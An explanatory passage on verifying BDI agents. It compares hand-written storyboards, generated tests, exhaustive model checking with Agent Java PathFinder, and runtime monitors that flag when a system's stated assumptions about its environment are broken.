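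In both studies, people decided in advance what could happen and wrote the requirements that served as the oracle. The simulated person in the table study can get bored but cannot drop a table leg, because none of the 38 beliefs leads to that. A reward for using many plans can also go to tests that miss a fault. In the go-home agent example, the three storyboards that missed the bicycle fault already used all three plans, so they would have earned the full reward.

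### Exploring every combination of beliefs

A test generator still runs only a sample of the possible scenarios, while a model checker runs through all of them if the agent can reach only a limited number of distinct states. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) did this for BDI agents with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. Many model checkers examine a simplified description of a program, but AJPF runs the agent's own code on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and continue differently.

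The check works as follows:

1. The researchers list the beliefs that could reach the agent from its sensors and from other agents' messages.
2. The agent runs until it takes an action. The environment then supplies some combination of the listed beliefs.
3. AJPF follows one combination and later returns to try each of the others. The same happens after every subsequent action.
4. If a run reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, there is no need to explore it again.
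5. If any run violates the stated property, AJPF reports that run as a counterexample.

Step 4 makes the method feasible when there are many paths. If two evenings with different histories leave the go-home agent with the same beliefs, intentions and tried plans, AJPF explores the possible continuations only once, whereas all-paths testing would need separate tests for each history.

One of the study's examples is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at the speed limit unless it is too close to the car ahead. The property is:

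```
□ (A_car accelerate → B_car safe)
```

The square means "at every moment", A refers to the action the agent has just taken, and B refers to what it believes. The formula therefore means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car ahead. The agent could receive any combination of four beliefs: that the distance is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating and that the driver is braking. Some of the 16 combinations have the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken sensor could report this.

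For the go-home agent, a tester might check that it never starts to cycle unless it believes it has a bicycle. The agent would pass and the fault would remain, because Plan B's context condition guarantees this property. If the tester instead required the agent to believe it is at the office whenever it starts to cycle, AJPF would return a counterexample, an evening with a late train and dry weather at 17:10. Thinking of the general rule is much easier than imagining that evening, but someone still has to realise that the bicycle's location matters.

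A property can also be too easy to satisfy. A car that never moved would pass the cruise-control check, because it would never accelerate in unsafe conditions. So designers also need properties about what the agent should achieve, and these usually hold only if the environment responds as the agent needs.

### What model checking found in the satellites

The study's most useful evidence concerns software that other tests had already covered. Dennis and colleagues had built agents to control satellites flying in formation. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch to the second if the first broke. The team had tested the agents in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware failures at chosen moments, and on physical models, which they pushed off course.

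Model checking then revealed cases that the agents could not handle. In one, a thruster broke after the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, the agent had successfully switched fuel lines, but the thruster was reported broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. The faults depended on when information arrived, which a person choosing failures one by one can easily overlook. The paper does not report how many scenarios the team had tried beforehand, so it is unclear how thorough their testing had been.

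Checking every combination quickly becomes expensive. With *n* true-or-false beliefs, the environment can supply 2ⁿ combinations after every action. The satellite checks ran on a laptop and grew as follows:

| Thrusters that could break | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Three | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The three checks used different properties, so the number of thrusters does not account for all the growth. The check with one thruster required the agent to reach its position despite the breakage. The researchers could not extend this property to three thrusters because AJPF would have taken too long. The check with three thrusters used a weaker property, under which the agent either reaches its position or believes that a thruster is broken.

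An agent as large as the Daimler system would have far too many combinations to check without some way to rule some out. Dennis and colleagues also simplified the timing by treating reasoning as instantaneous, so beliefs could change only when the agent acted. Like the coarser simulations described earlier, such a check cannot cover rain that starts while the agent is deliberating.

### Beliefs and facts

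AJPF establishes that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true. The go-home agent with a rain sensor under a porch roof would satisfy "never cycle if you believe it is raining" and still cycle in the rain. In the cruise-control example, Dennis and colleagues assume that the car's belief that it is safe comes from a correct calculation. They took the formula for a safe distance from another group, who had separately proved that it prevents collisions.

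Dennis and colleagues prefer to prove properties of the agent alone and then state each further assumption openly. A proof about the whole system would need a detailed model of the world, and the assumptions hidden in that model would be hard for others to find.

Their search-and-rescue example shows how this works. A robot looks for a person in a grid of nine squares. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, the researchers have to add three assumptions:

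- the robot sees a person exactly when they are in the same square;
- the robot is always where it believes it is;
- the person does not move.

The conclusion follows logically from these assumptions, but the proof fails without the last one, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has just left. A storyboard whose script keeps the person still relies on the same kind of assumption, but its author doesn't have to write it down.

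The method has continued to influence how researchers design such systems. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend that a robot in a nuclear waste store leave its high-level decisions to a BDI agent and use machine learning only for narrower tasks such as recognising images. One reason they give is that AJPF can exhaustively check the agent's actual code before it runs, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down. They had not yet implemented the design, so their recommendation isn't evidence of what engineers do in practice.

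### Watching for broken assumptions

Assumptions also make model checking faster, because AJPF can skip any combination they rule out. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, measured the effect on a cruise-control agent. With no assumptions, a check took nearly 19 minutes and covered 949 states. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never brakes and accelerates at the same time. This reduced the check to under five minutes and 355 states.

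A real driver may do what the researchers assumed no driver would. To demonstrate this risk, they changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. The property they checked was, roughly, that the car will always eventually either believe it is safe or be braking. Without assumptions, this was false, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. When they assumed that drivers do not do this, the property held and the agent passed. In a motorway simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could still cause a crash, which did not contradict the proof because its assumption excluded such drivers.

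Their remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that observes the running system and compares what happens with the assumptions. The researchers write the assumptions once, and software generates both the model checker's environment and the monitor from them, which keeps the two consistent with each other. During a run, the monitor receives each new belief and each action as an event. It tracks which events the assumptions allow next and reports any others. In the simulated crash, it logged a violation when the driver accelerated.

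Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a more readable language for writing assumptions. It has three kinds of constraint, which would also suit the go-home agent:

| Constraint | Example from the 2021 paper | Possible assumption for the go-home agent |
|---|---|---|
| When | When the car believes the driver is accelerating, it believes it is safe | When the agent believes it has a bicycle, it believes it is at the office |
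| Before | The car believes the driver has accelerated before it believes it is at the speed limit | The agent believes it is at the station before it believes the train is delayed |
| Cause | Opening a rover's camera mast causes the rover to believe the mast is open | Catching the bus causes the agent to believe it is at the stop near home |

Each assumption in the last column could be false in one of the unforeseen situations discussed earlier. The "before" constraint fails if the railway announces the delay while the agent is still at its desk, and the "cause" constraint fails if the bus stops halfway and the agent perceives that it is somewhere else.

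If the designers included the "when" constraint in a model check, AJPF would skip every case in which the agent is at the station and believes it has a bicycle. Those are the cases that expose the fault in Plan B, so the false assumption would hide it. The monitor, however, would report a violation the first time the agent walked to the station while still believing it had a bicycle, even on a rainy evening with a punctual train, when the agent makes no mistake and passes its storyboard. A monitor can therefore reveal a misunderstanding before it causes a failure.

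### What to do about a mismatch

A violation means that the agent is in a situation the model check did not cover, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If this happens during testing, the developers can correct the assumption and repeat the check. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a deployed system hand control to a person, switch to a failsafe, or reason about whether its current situation is safe. Somebody still has to design these responses. In the motorway simulation, the monitor only logged the unsafe acceleration, and logging alone would not have prevented a crash.

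In the 2021 cruise-control tests, the monitor took about half a millisecond on average to process an event and barely changed the system's memory use. A warning's usefulness depends on how much time remains to act on it. The go-home agent's owner could easily deal with a message that the bus had stopped in the wrong place, but a driver whose car hands over control in the middle of an emergency may have only a second or two to react.

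In larger systems, assumptions can determine whether model checking finishes at all. The 2021 paper also describes a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, which patrols four points and moves its arm and camera mast along the way. The model checker ran out of memory without assumptions, but with them it explored 10,438 states in 51 seconds and confirmed the property. Some assumptions ruled out impossible states, such as a mast that is both open and closed. Others required every command to the mast and arm to work, so the proof did not cover a jammed mast, even though recovering from failed actions is one of the main purposes of a BDI agent. The monitor could report the jam, but the check would not have shown whether the agent could cope with it.

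A monitor detects only departures from assumptions that someone wrote down. If the designers assume nothing about how the listed beliefs combine and check every combination, the monitor has nothing to report, because every combination is allowed. The list of beliefs is also an assumption. If it includes no belief about ice, neither the model checker nor the monitor will account for ice.

The monitor receives the same processed information as the agent. If the rain sensor is under a roof, both will receive "not raining", and no constraint will be broken. The designers could add a second source, such as a weather service, and assume that the two agree. The monitor could then report a disagreement, but not which source was wrong.

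Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, presents model checking and monitoring as parts of one approach that also checks the system's other components separately. But Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, observe that traditional methods often keep evidence gathered during development apart from evidence gathered in use, which leaves safety arguments that cannot adapt when the system or its surroundings change. For the go-home agent, a new bus timetable could make an old assumption false even if the agent's code stayed the same.

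### The methods compared

| Method | Who supplies the situations | Who supplies the oracle | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written storyboard | The author, one story at a time | The author, by listing the expected decisions | The agent made the expected decisions in that story |
| Generated tests | A program, within the variables, ranges and plans that people defined | People, by writing requirements or a fitness measure and judging the results | The agent met the requirements in the scenarios the program tried |
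| Model checking | A program, by trying every combination of the beliefs people listed, except those they assumed impossible | People, by writing a formal property | The agent's decisions satisfy the property whatever combinations arrive, as long as the assumptions hold |
| Runtime monitoring | The world in which the agent operates | People, by writing down the assumptions | Nothing the monitor has observed so far has broken a written assumption |
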